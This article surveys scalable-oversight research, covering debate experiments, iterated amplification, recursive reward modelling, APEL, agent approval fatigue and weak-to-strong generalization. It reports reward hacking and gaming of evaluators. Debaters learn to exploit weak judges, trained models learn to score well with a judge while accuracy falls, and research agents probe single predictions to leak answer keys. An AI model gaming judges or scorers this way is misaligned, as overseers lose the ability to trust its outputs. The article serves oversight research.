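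A judge who knows nothing about aviation policy may still have heard of Concorde, and knowing about it is enough to reject the false argument. A judge who hasn't heard of it has only the two systems' conflicting claims to go on.

The researchers also made the false side harder to defend by requiring it to deny that anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. Without that restriction, a debater could have accepted that Concorde existed and pointed out that the US government had funded its own supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them.

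### When the debaters can read what the judge can't

In early experiments, debates of one or two turns about a long story didn't significantly help human judges answer questions about it, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recount in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In their own experiment, they let judges ask questions and direct the debate. They also dropped Irving and colleagues' rule that judges should automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie.

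In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Michael explained that the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge couldn't see. They could quote from it, and the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for one answer and had a 50% chance of being given the wrong one. Michael described this arrangement, called consultancy, as a stand-in for RLHF, because the evaluator hears only one side.

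Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors in consultancies happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote a passage that the other debater left out.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again with a text hidden from the judges. Debate helped both human judges and weaker AI judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped them further.

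These judges lacked access to the text more than they lacked expertise, so we can learn little from these results about judges who can read the evidence but not understand it. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges without hiding anything from them, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

### Ordinary judges and unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues (2026) used topics that most people know little about instead of hiding a text from participants. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false in each, about ten developments such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. They recruited people through Prolific and analysed 507 responses.

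Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether anyone had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading a debate or questioning an AI consultant, most of them answered the specific question again. Some participants later discussed the question in groups, but the table shows their answers before the discussion:

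| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate (main group) | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Read a debate, before talking to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Read a debate, before talking to two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

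The main group's gain was statistically significant, and it doesn't seem to have come from people just guessing again, which would make them as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. After the debate, 35% of those who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After the consultancy, 41% of those who had been wrong and 44% of those who had been right changed theirs, as we would expect if people tended to follow the consultant, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

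The other two groups read the same kind of debate but gained less, and neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The effect of debate is therefore probably closer to 10 percentage points than to the 16 points in the main group.

That is a modest improvement, since judges still picked the false statement about four times in ten. The main group's final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it isn't clearly better than chance. The combined figure of 58.6% has a margin of about 5 points, so it is clearly better than chance if we ignore that some judges read the same debate.

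### Why the judges started below chance

The main group started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of the participants to hold the false general belief and written each false statement to fit it. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will naturally doubt that the US banned supersonic passenger flights.

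In the main group, 20.0% of people with the false general belief began with the right specific answer, compared with 61.7% of people with the true belief. Those with the false belief did much worse than chance.

After the debate, 44.4% of the misinformed judges were right, as were 70.2% of the others. Most of the gain came from the misinformed judges, who had the most room to improve, but in every version of the experiment they still chose the false statement more often than the true one. A system trained to win debates in front of such judges would do better by defending the false statement, even though each debate made the judges more accurate.

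Carro and colleagues didn't tell the debaters what the judge believed. A debater with this information could argue for the truth in front of well-informed judges and for the falsehood in front of others. Williams and colleagues trained models that similarly learned to treat susceptible users differently.

### Is debate better than consultancy?

A significant gain after debate and no significant gain after consultancy don't by themselves show that debate works better. The two groups also started 10 points apart. The consultancy group had a smaller share of misinformed people, and its misinformed people were right 37.5% of the time at the start, compared with 20.0% in the debate group.

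In a rough comparison of the published figures, the debate group ended up 9 points more accurate than the consultancy group, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The two groups' changes in accuracy differed by more, about 19 points, which is less likely to be chance. Some of that difference may have arisen only because the debate group had more room to improve.

Carro and colleagues also directly compared two versions of debate. In the second version, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as the main group. The researchers took this as a sign that people can apply what they learn to related questions. But the evidence is weak, because the true difference between the versions could be anywhere from 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other.

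Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate, while debate raised confidence from 58 to 68.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) directly compared debate with consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using claims about COVID-19. Human judges were significantly more accurate with debate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. This was true even of people with strong prior beliefs, which is encouraging because most people have firmer opinions about COVID-19 than about a technical subject like nuclear fusion. But Carro and colleagues note that debate helped people less in that study than in their own.

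### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and combined the answers each group's members had already given. A simple majority vote was right in 62.5% of the groups. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised this to 65.3%, the highest human score in the study. Under this rule, one judge who is 90% confident outvotes two who are each 40% confident.

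Even an unweighted majority vote would produce most of the improvement over a single judge. If three independent judges were each right 58.6% of the time, their majority would be right about 63% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence increased the number of correct groups from 45 to 47.

Voting also wasn't reliable in groups where most members had started with the false general belief. After the debate, their weighted vote was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the other groups.

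Weighting judgements by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right, as they were in this experiment. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% across the whole analysed sample. A developer could keep only those confident judgements, but that would mean discarding nearly three-quarters of the labels.

Discussing the question with other judges did not make people more accurate. The 127 people in human discussion groups had a neutral coordinator and 3 to 10 minutes to talk. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this change could be due to chance.

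### Do AI judges learn from debates?

Using AI judges would avoid the need to pay people to read debates. In the same study, however, when the researchers didn't assign beliefs to the AI judges, debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one of the eight, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn than the human judges did.

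Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs. Under these instructions, debate significantly improved the overall accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat less accurate when its assigned belief was false. The models may not have treated an assigned belief as people treat a real one, especially because the researchers also told them to change their minds if they met a strong argument.

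Discussion sometimes made AI judges worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In groups of seven that mixed models, discussion that didn't require agreement raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed groups also had different demographic descriptions in their instructions, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models.

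The order of the arguments strongly affected small models' judgments. When it had no assigned belief, Google's Gemma was right 67.7% of the time if the case for the true statement came first and 27.3% if it came second. In the group's 2025 experiments, where debaters took turns and could answer each other, the AI judge favoured whichever side spoke second. Researchers can cancel either bias by showing each order to half of the judges, but only if the cases make sense either way.

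The judge may also need a minimum level of ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was good enough. A judge who can't follow a debater's objection gains little from hearing it. Their paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), cites work by Engels and colleagues comparing four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but in all four games the rate fell as the system being supervised became stronger.

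### How rhetoric moves a verdict

Carro and colleagues' debaters had to be persuasive but were given no particular tricks to use. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested four such tricks on 369 people recruited through Prolific.

One experiment used four detective stories, such as one about a stolen diamond necklace. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges hadn't read the story, so they relied on the debaters, who had to stick to its facts. Each debater gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The judge then named who they thought was guilty and earned a 50-cent bonus if they were right.

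In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use a rhetorical technique. The debater might keep framing the whole case around its opening facts, pad its argument with extra detail, use legal or forensic jargon, or rely on a logical fallacy. The side with the rewritten case was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

On average, these techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, but none was statistically significant because only about 75 people judged each one. The experiment gives good evidence that the techniques work on average but can't show which of them work.

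The figure of 8.6 is half the difference between two conditions. When the first speaker used a technique, 66.9% of judges chose that side. When the second speaker used one, 49.7% did. But when neither side used a technique, 70.8% chose the first speaker, so using one didn't seem to help that side. Perhaps the techniques mainly help the second speaker, or perhaps the 72 people who judged the debates without techniques happened to favour the first.

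How Liu and colleagues chose the debates also affects the result. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the technique and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure how much jargon or padding matters in an ordinary debate. They may be a better guide to what would happen in training, which also keeps whatever persuades the judge.

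Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues treated this as an effect of speaking order. But the correct side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference may exist just because the first two were easier.

### Can judges spot the tricks?

When asked after their verdicts, only 30% of the people who had judged a rewritten debate correctly identified which side had used a biased style. Those who identified it had sided with that side less often than those who didn't (48% versus 63%). Noticing a biased style may help people resist it, but people may also have been quicker to find fault with the side they had already rejected. About half of the people who judged a plain debate also reported bias, even though the researchers hadn't added any.

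Knowing about a technique beforehand didn't help judges, and neither did experience judging debates. People who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else who explained their reasoning. But this advantage came mostly from the story about the necklace, where the thief's heel marks in the carpet revealed the answer. In the story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Telling judges to look for physical evidence would help only when the debate contains some that points to the right answer.

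### Do the two October studies conflict?

Carro and colleagues found that people judge better after a debate than before it, while Liu and colleagues found that style can change who wins. Both findings can be true, because a debate can give judges useful facts and still allow a skilled speaker to mislead them.

However, the two effects are similar in size. Debate raised accuracy by about 10 points across Carro and colleagues' three groups, to 58.6%. If only the false side used Liu and colleagues' techniques, and they worked as well on science questions as on detective stories, accuracy would fall back to about 50%. If both sides used them, their effects might cancel out. In the detective stories, where each side used them equally often, judges were right 51.5% of the time in the rewritten debates and 51.4% in the plain ones.

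Those figures don't show whether the debates helped judges, so they don't necessarily contradict Carro and colleagues' results. Judges did no better than chance even after the plain debates, but they may not have started at chance, because Liu and colleagues had picked the innocent suspects whom readers of the stories most often suspected. The study also didn't ask judges for an opinion before the debate or test a group without one, so the debates might have raised accuracy from 40% or lowered it from 60%.

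The studies disagree about whether more confident judges are more accurate. Weighting votes by confidence gave the best human result in Carro and colleagues' study. But Liu and colleagues' judges rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, and those who chose 6 or 7 were right less than half the time, so the same weighting could have made the verdicts on the detective stories worse. A misleading clue can make someone feel certain, as it did for judges who suspected the colonel of taking the necklace because his baggy suit had large pockets. A developer would need to check that confidence tracks accuracy on each kind of question before relying on it.

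### What debaters learn in training

Neither study trained its debaters on the judges' verdicts, so neither can show whether debaters would discover such tricks on their own. Researchers have begun to test this with AI judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note that early attempts to train debaters didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. They reported the first clear improvement, using models that debated copies of themselves.

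*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with ordinary training on AI feedback. The experiments used mathematics problems with known answers and a fixed judge that was weaker than the model being trained. In ordinary training, one model wrote solutions and the judge scored them. In debate, another model criticised each solution before the judge decided.

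Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy rose briefly and then fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, as the team explains in a post with the same title. With a critic, scores and accuracy rose together, and the best accuracy was higher than in ordinary training. Developers would want to see the same pattern with human judges, on a task where somebody can check the answers.

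But the critic also earns its reward from the judge, so it too can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues warned that this is likely unless developers restrict what each side can do. Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. According to Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

Human judges could make this problem better or worse. A person may see through a trick that misleads a small language model, but may also fall for a confident tone or a long argument that would not sway the model. In mathematics, a critic can point to a specific wrong step, which a capable judge can check. In the detective stories, however, both debaters kept to the facts, so a judge may have chosen the wrong suspect without believing any false statement about the evidence.

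## Can a task be broken into questions a non-expert can answer?

A debate may help its judge, but the judge still has to decide the original question. Another approach is to split that question into smaller ones until a person can answer or check each one. Most people can't say which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, and the real results might not be known for ten years. But they may be able to compare average waiting times, or look up what a similar line cost to build.

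### Building up from simple questions

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used the transit example to explain a training method called iterated amplification. To answer a question, a person asks the model several smaller questions and combines its answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person answers only the questions they can manage alone, and the model learns to copy those simple answers. The person can then use the model for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, and the model learns those answers too. This continues as long as the person working with several copies of the model does better than the model alone. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it produces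 most of the training examples.

One of the test puzzles involved shuffling 64 items repeatedly in the same way. To find where an item ends up after 32 shuffles, you can ask where it is after 16, then ask where an item starting from that position ends up after another 16. A model that can answer for 16 shuffles can therefore help produce the answers for 32.

The method learned this and four other puzzles almost as quickly as ordinary training on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of right answers. However, a short program did the splitting instead of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments couldn't show whether people can split up real tasks.

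### Assistants for the evaluator

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to judging. In its method, recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants on easy tasks, then use those assistants to help them judge a system that does a harder task. That system can then help people judge one that does an even harder task.

Their example was an AI system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every novel would take far too long, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. A person uses this information to judge the novel, and a reward model learns from the judgement. Most educated people could do the assistant's work themselves, so they can judge whether the assistant does it well.

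Breaking a task into questions for non-experts depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce. A novel is usually easier to judge than to write, but judging the answer to a yes-or-no question means working out the answer. Leike and colleagues suggested asking for an explanation too, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to write. But people can find a wrong explanation convincing, as the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

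The assistant also has to check everything that matters. If it never checks whether the plot is original, the system can copy an existing plot without losing any reward.

### Summarising a book in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this approach with real people on books averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until there was one summary of the whole book.

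People trained the model by writing example summaries and comparing pairs of its summaries. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from, either a passage of the book or a set of shorter summaries, so they didn't have to read the whole book.

Splitting book summarization into small tasks saved a great deal of time. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. Together, that was more than 50 times as long as one small task. A passage took about two and a half minutes to read, and each comparison took another minute and a half. Training on only the opening section of each book worked about as well as training on the whole book.

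To test the model, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that weren't in its training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's. As in sandwiching, the graders knew more than the people who had supervised the training. They gave a score of 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries, and a 5 to more than 15%. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human-written ones.

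The evaluators during training had enough expertise but too little time. The experiment therefore shows that splitting a task can reduce the time needed to give feedback, but it doesn't show whether splitting helps people judge a subject they don't understand.

### What is lost when nobody sees the whole

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model summarised this as a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. An evaluator who saw only the passage could easily accept the mistake, and an evaluator at the next level would see only the summary.

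Summaries also lose things that aren't in any single passage. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the ending. Love or resentment may build through many small moments, each too minor to mention in a chapter summary. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and some left out large parts of the story. Its best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* began with his election as president and skipped his childhood and marriage.

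Errors also accumulate. If each small answer is right 95% of the time and the final answer depends on ten of them, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. In the book experiment, whole-book summaries got significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. An accurate summary of an inaccurate summary could get full marks, because people judged each summary only against the text it was made from. They also agreed with each other less when that text was incoherent, so their feedback became less reliable as errors built up.

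Wu and colleagues suggested letting evaluators use the short summaries as a guide and return to the book when something was confusing. They didn't try this, partly because their model could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, but the evaluator would still have to notice that something was wrong, and could miss a plausible error such as a made-up marriage proposal in a summary of a Jane Austen novel.

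### Judging a database query by its results

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) studied evaluators who really lacked the relevant expertise in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. A language model can translate an English question into SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. Someone who doesn't know SQL can't check the resulting query by reading it, and even a programmer may miss a mistake.

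Suppose the question is "What are the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog?" One plausible query lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then returns any name on both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, the query returns "Alice", although neither has both pets. A non-expert can see this mistake by looking at a table with two students and two pets.

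Zhong and colleagues built a system called APEL that searches for revealing tables like this one. OpenAI's Codex model writes many queries for the same question, and APEL keeps up to 16 that behave differently. It then generates large random databases, looks for one on which the queries give different results, and deletes rows until the database is small enough to read. The person sees the question, the small database and up to six possible results, and chooses the correct result or "none of the above".

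People make mistakes, so APEL doesn't discard a query after one unfavourable answer. Instead it updates the probability that each query is correct. It starts from how often Codex wrote each query, and initially assumes that people know the answer 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random. With three options, someone would then pick the correct one with probability 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8, and each wrong one with probability 0.1. If a query starts with a 40% chance of being correct and the person picks its result, its new probability is

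(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.84.

A second answer in its favour, on a different database, would raise this to about 98%.

Eleven university students with no experience of SQL watched a 12-minute video and then used the system on 240 questions. This table shows how often the final query was correct:

| Difficulty of the question | Codex alone | Students using APEL | Original expert labels |
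|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% |
| All questions | 59% | 75% | 75% |

The students chose the correct result only 72% of the time, but APEL combined the answers of two or three students with Codex's guesses. The comparison with experts may slightly favor APEL, because the experts had no help from Codex. Two of the researchers also used APEL to make the answer key. They corrected 61 of the 240 expert labels, though an author of the original dataset endorsed the corrections.

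The method can't succeed if Codex never writes a correct query, which happened for 12% of the questions. It also searches for databases on which the queries disagree, so it could miss a mistake that all of them share. And the results don't show whether a query is slow or hard for other programmers to read.

Most importantly, the person has to recognise the right result. This is easy when the result is a table of pets, but a layperson who sees a drug dose calculated by a program may not know whether it is safe.

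### Specifying a website through closed questions

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) asked for people's judgement before an AI system wrote any code. They studied "vibe coding", in which someone describes the software they want in everyday language and lets AI build it. A user might ask for a recipe-sharing site without saying who can post recipes or how people should log in. The system would then have to guess, and the user might not be able to tell from the code what it had guessed.

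Their method turns the request into a tree of topics with five main branches: an overview, core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and user experience design. It works through the smaller topics one at a time, asking the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" if a question doesn't matter to them, or "don't know" if they don't understand it.

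After each topic, the system adds a summary of the user's preferences to a running record and revises the remaining tree. Once it has covered every topic, it writes a requirements document describing what the website should do.

In one test, a person had to specify a tool that warns website owners when their site is slow. The system asked whether the tool should send alerts only for serious problems, for small changes too, or at a level in between, and recommended the middle option. It also asked how to define "slow". The person answered "recommended" to both questions. These answers took little effort but gave the system almost no information about what the person wanted.

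To measure how well the documents matched users' wishes, Zhou and colleagues needed to know those wishes in advance. They had a language model write target documents based on 37 real websites. A simulated user, played by the DeepSeek-R1 model, received the target and answered questions as a non-expert would. An AI judge then calculated the share of the target's requirements that the new document met:

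| Model that wrote the document | Its coding tool, without questions | Free-form chat | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline gain of 54% is for the tree over free-form chat, using Gemini. The gain over Gemini's coding tool was about 19%. With Claude, the tree scored only slightly higher than the coding tool.

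The two averages used to calculate the 54% gain also aren't simple averages of the scores for the document's five parts, although most of the published averages are. Simple averages would be 0.403 for chat and 0.528 for the tree, a gain of 31%. By the same calculation, GPT-5's gain over chat would be 18% instead of 33%.

The coding tools saw only the user's opening request, so a method that could question someone who had the target document had an advantage. But free-form chat had the same advantage and still scored lower than the coding tool for two of the three models. The form of the questions therefore seems to matter, at least for simulated users, whose answers matched those of human annotators 67.7% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time.

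In one of two small tests with people, Zhou and colleagues hired a non-expert to work through ten cases with GPT-5. The documents matched the targets better as the person answered more questions, but the test didn't include another method for comparison. The researchers also gave the person the requirements, so the test didn't show whether the questions help people who are unsure what they want.

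In the other test, an AI coding system built websites from documents produced with and without the tree of questions. Human judges scored the websites that worked well enough to put online and gave higher scores to those based on the tree. An AI judge also scored the tree-based websites higher, at 0.656 compared with 0.338 for the others.

The researchers also trained the model that asks the questions, rewarding it when simulated users said "don't care" less often. This raised the document score only from about 0.53 to 0.54. Adding rewards based on the target documents raised it to 0.56, but a developer wouldn't have those documents for real users.

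The method works best for questions that users are best placed to answer, such as who the site is for. They can answer "Don't know" when a question is beyond them. But Zhou and colleagues warned that an early misunderstanding could grow as later questions build on it, and they didn't fully study how to supervise the code written afterwards.

### When an agent works for hours

An AI agent that builds the website may take hundreds of steps, such as editing files, installing software and running tests. Developers often have the agent ask for permission before some of these steps. If the agent asked 200 times and the user spent 30 seconds on each request, answering them would take 100 minutes.

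According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), people who are asked to approve an agent's actions stop checking them closely in practice. This "approval fatigue" gets worse because agents produce plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can read them. Answering yes or no is easy, but the user may need to understand the whole plan to know whether a single command is safe.

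Mitchell and colleagues cited a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which even experienced developers relied on shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Someone who can't program would have even less basis for judging the agent's work.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed other research and people's own accounts but collected no approval data, so their work isn't direct evidence of how often people approve steps they don't understand. They also considered the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They replied that people can evaluate a search result before using it, whereas supervising an agent means following a long plan while the agent carries it out.

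One of their suggestions is that developers plant known errors in an agent's work and record how often the reviewer catches them, which would help to measure the problem. Developers could also let software check whatever doesn't require human judgement, and have agents ask permission only for decisions that do. The problem matters for training as well as safety, because developers who treat approvals as a sign of success may train agents to write plans that are easy to approve.

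### Errors that lie between the parts

Even a careful reviewer can miss an error caused by a combination of steps that each look reasonable on their own. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a temporary folder and, an hour later, make that folder public so that a colleague can download a different file, also exposing the list.

The same thing can happen with the transit designs. The person who checks the cost may assume a train every 20 minutes, while the person who checks the waiting times assumes one every five. Both sets of calculations could be correct, but the city couldn't run a train every five minutes for the cost of running one every 20.

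Christiano and colleagues replied that splitting a task only has to help a little. If several copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, the model can learn from the improvement, and the process can repeat. The copies can also work one after another, so the copy that estimates the cost could see the timetable first.

They also pointed out that the trained model doesn't have to split up the task as the person did. It may learn to consider the whole problem and notice connections that the separate parts hid. But it learns from answers that people produced by splitting the task, so if those answers always miss the same kind of error, training will reward the model for missing it too.

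Leike and colleagues proposed having one AI system suggest how to divide the judging and another look for anything the first had left out. The second system could point out, for example, that nobody had checked whether the timetable matched the budget. They also suggested judging the division by its real-world results, although for a transit system that would mean waiting years. They left open whether small mistakes by the assistants would lead to larger ones in the systems the assistants helped train.

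Mitchell and colleagues recommended showing an agent's related actions together, after it has finished a logical unit of work. A reviewer who saw both steps involving the customer list side by side would be more likely to notice the leak. But someone has to know that the steps are related, and the steps may be hours apart.

The database experiment avoids much of this problem because people judge what the whole query does on a small example. The query about pets produced correct lists of cat owners' names and dog owners' names but combined them incorrectly. A table with two students called Alice was enough to reveal the mistake.

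## How much of the judging can be left to models?

Splitting a task makes each question easier but creates more questions for someone to answer. Developers have tried to reduce the work people do in three ways: training a model on imperfect or easy labels and relying on it to generalise, having an AI judge apply principles that people wrote, and reserving expert time for the outputs that need it most. Each approach can teach a model to get good ratings from its evaluators instead of doing the task, and each needs a different check to detect this.

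### A student that does better than its teacher

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) started from the idea that a large language model may already have learned more about a task than the person supervising it knows. For example, a model that can write complicated code can probably judge to some extent whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor may only need to show the model which question to answer, and a few wrong labels might not matter. Weak-to-strong generalisation means that a strong model does better than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from.

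The researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on right answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on right answers to see how well it could do, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

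If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has closed 12 of the 20 percentage points between the other two, a share of 0.6. A share of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as the ceiling model, which learned from right answers. The share doesn't show how big the gap was, so a student that closed 0.6 points of a one-point gap would also score 0.6.

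Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 standard language tests, such as judging whether a review is positive, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On the third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10%.

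Simple changes helped on some tasks, but no method worked on every task. One change was to reward the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. Using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped with chess but made no difference to the reward models.

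### Why the student copies some mistakes and not others

Training rewards the student for matching the labels, including the wrong ones. With a weak supervisor and a much stronger student, accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data, because the student had begun to learn the supervisor's errors.

Random errors are hard for a student model to copy. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 medical questions and gets 200 wrong at random. About 80% of the labels on any topic are still right, so the pattern the student can learn is the right answer. To reproduce the errors, it would have to memorise individual questions, which wouldn't help it predict labels for new ones. But if the supervisor believes that antibiotics cure colds, and all 200 errors are on questions that depend on this belief, then the easiest way to predict those labels is to learn the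 false belief. A student that does so will also be wrong about colds.

Burns and colleagues gave student models labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. The students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors were random, but hardly improved on the supervisor when they could easily predict the errors. In the most extreme version, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to the end of every question. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and rewarding confidence raised it only to about 0.05.

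Copying supervisors' mistakes is a particular problem when the supervisors are human. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of these mistakes, perhaps because they had not been trained to imitate small models. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so it may be very easy for a powerful model to predict what a layperson would say. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their results could therefore be too optimistic. The models had also probably read about many of the test questions, so their knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out.

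An experiment with image models addressed the second concern, because the student had never seen any labels and so could not have learned the right answers from reading. A supervisor that recognised 56.6% of pictures trained a student that recognised 64.2%. The ceiling was 74.9%, so the student closed about 42% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling.

### From 0.23 to 0.97, and back to nothing

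Later theoretical work supports the warning about copied errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) showed in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that, with plentiful data, a student first corrects wrong labels but can lose the gain if training goes on too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against excessive training. Knowing when to stop is difficult, however. Burns and colleagues gained about 15 points on the language tests by stopping at the best moment, but they needed the right answers to find that moment, which they called cheating.

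*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that earlier studies generally assumed clean data, although in practice both the teacher and the data often have systematic biases. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to estimate which of the teacher's labels are right, because wrong labels given with high confidence can do great damage when the new questions differ from those the teacher learned on.

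AI agents searching for better training methods achieved a much higher score, in work the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the search to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor and student were small models, with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

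The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the share recovered, which the scoring program calculated from the right answers. A developer wouldn't have this help on a task nobody can judge. Agents exploited it by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best. They also changed single predictions to see whether the score went up, which revealed the answers to those questions. The researchers had anticipated none of these tricks and concluded that anyone testing an agent's method should use entirely new datasets.

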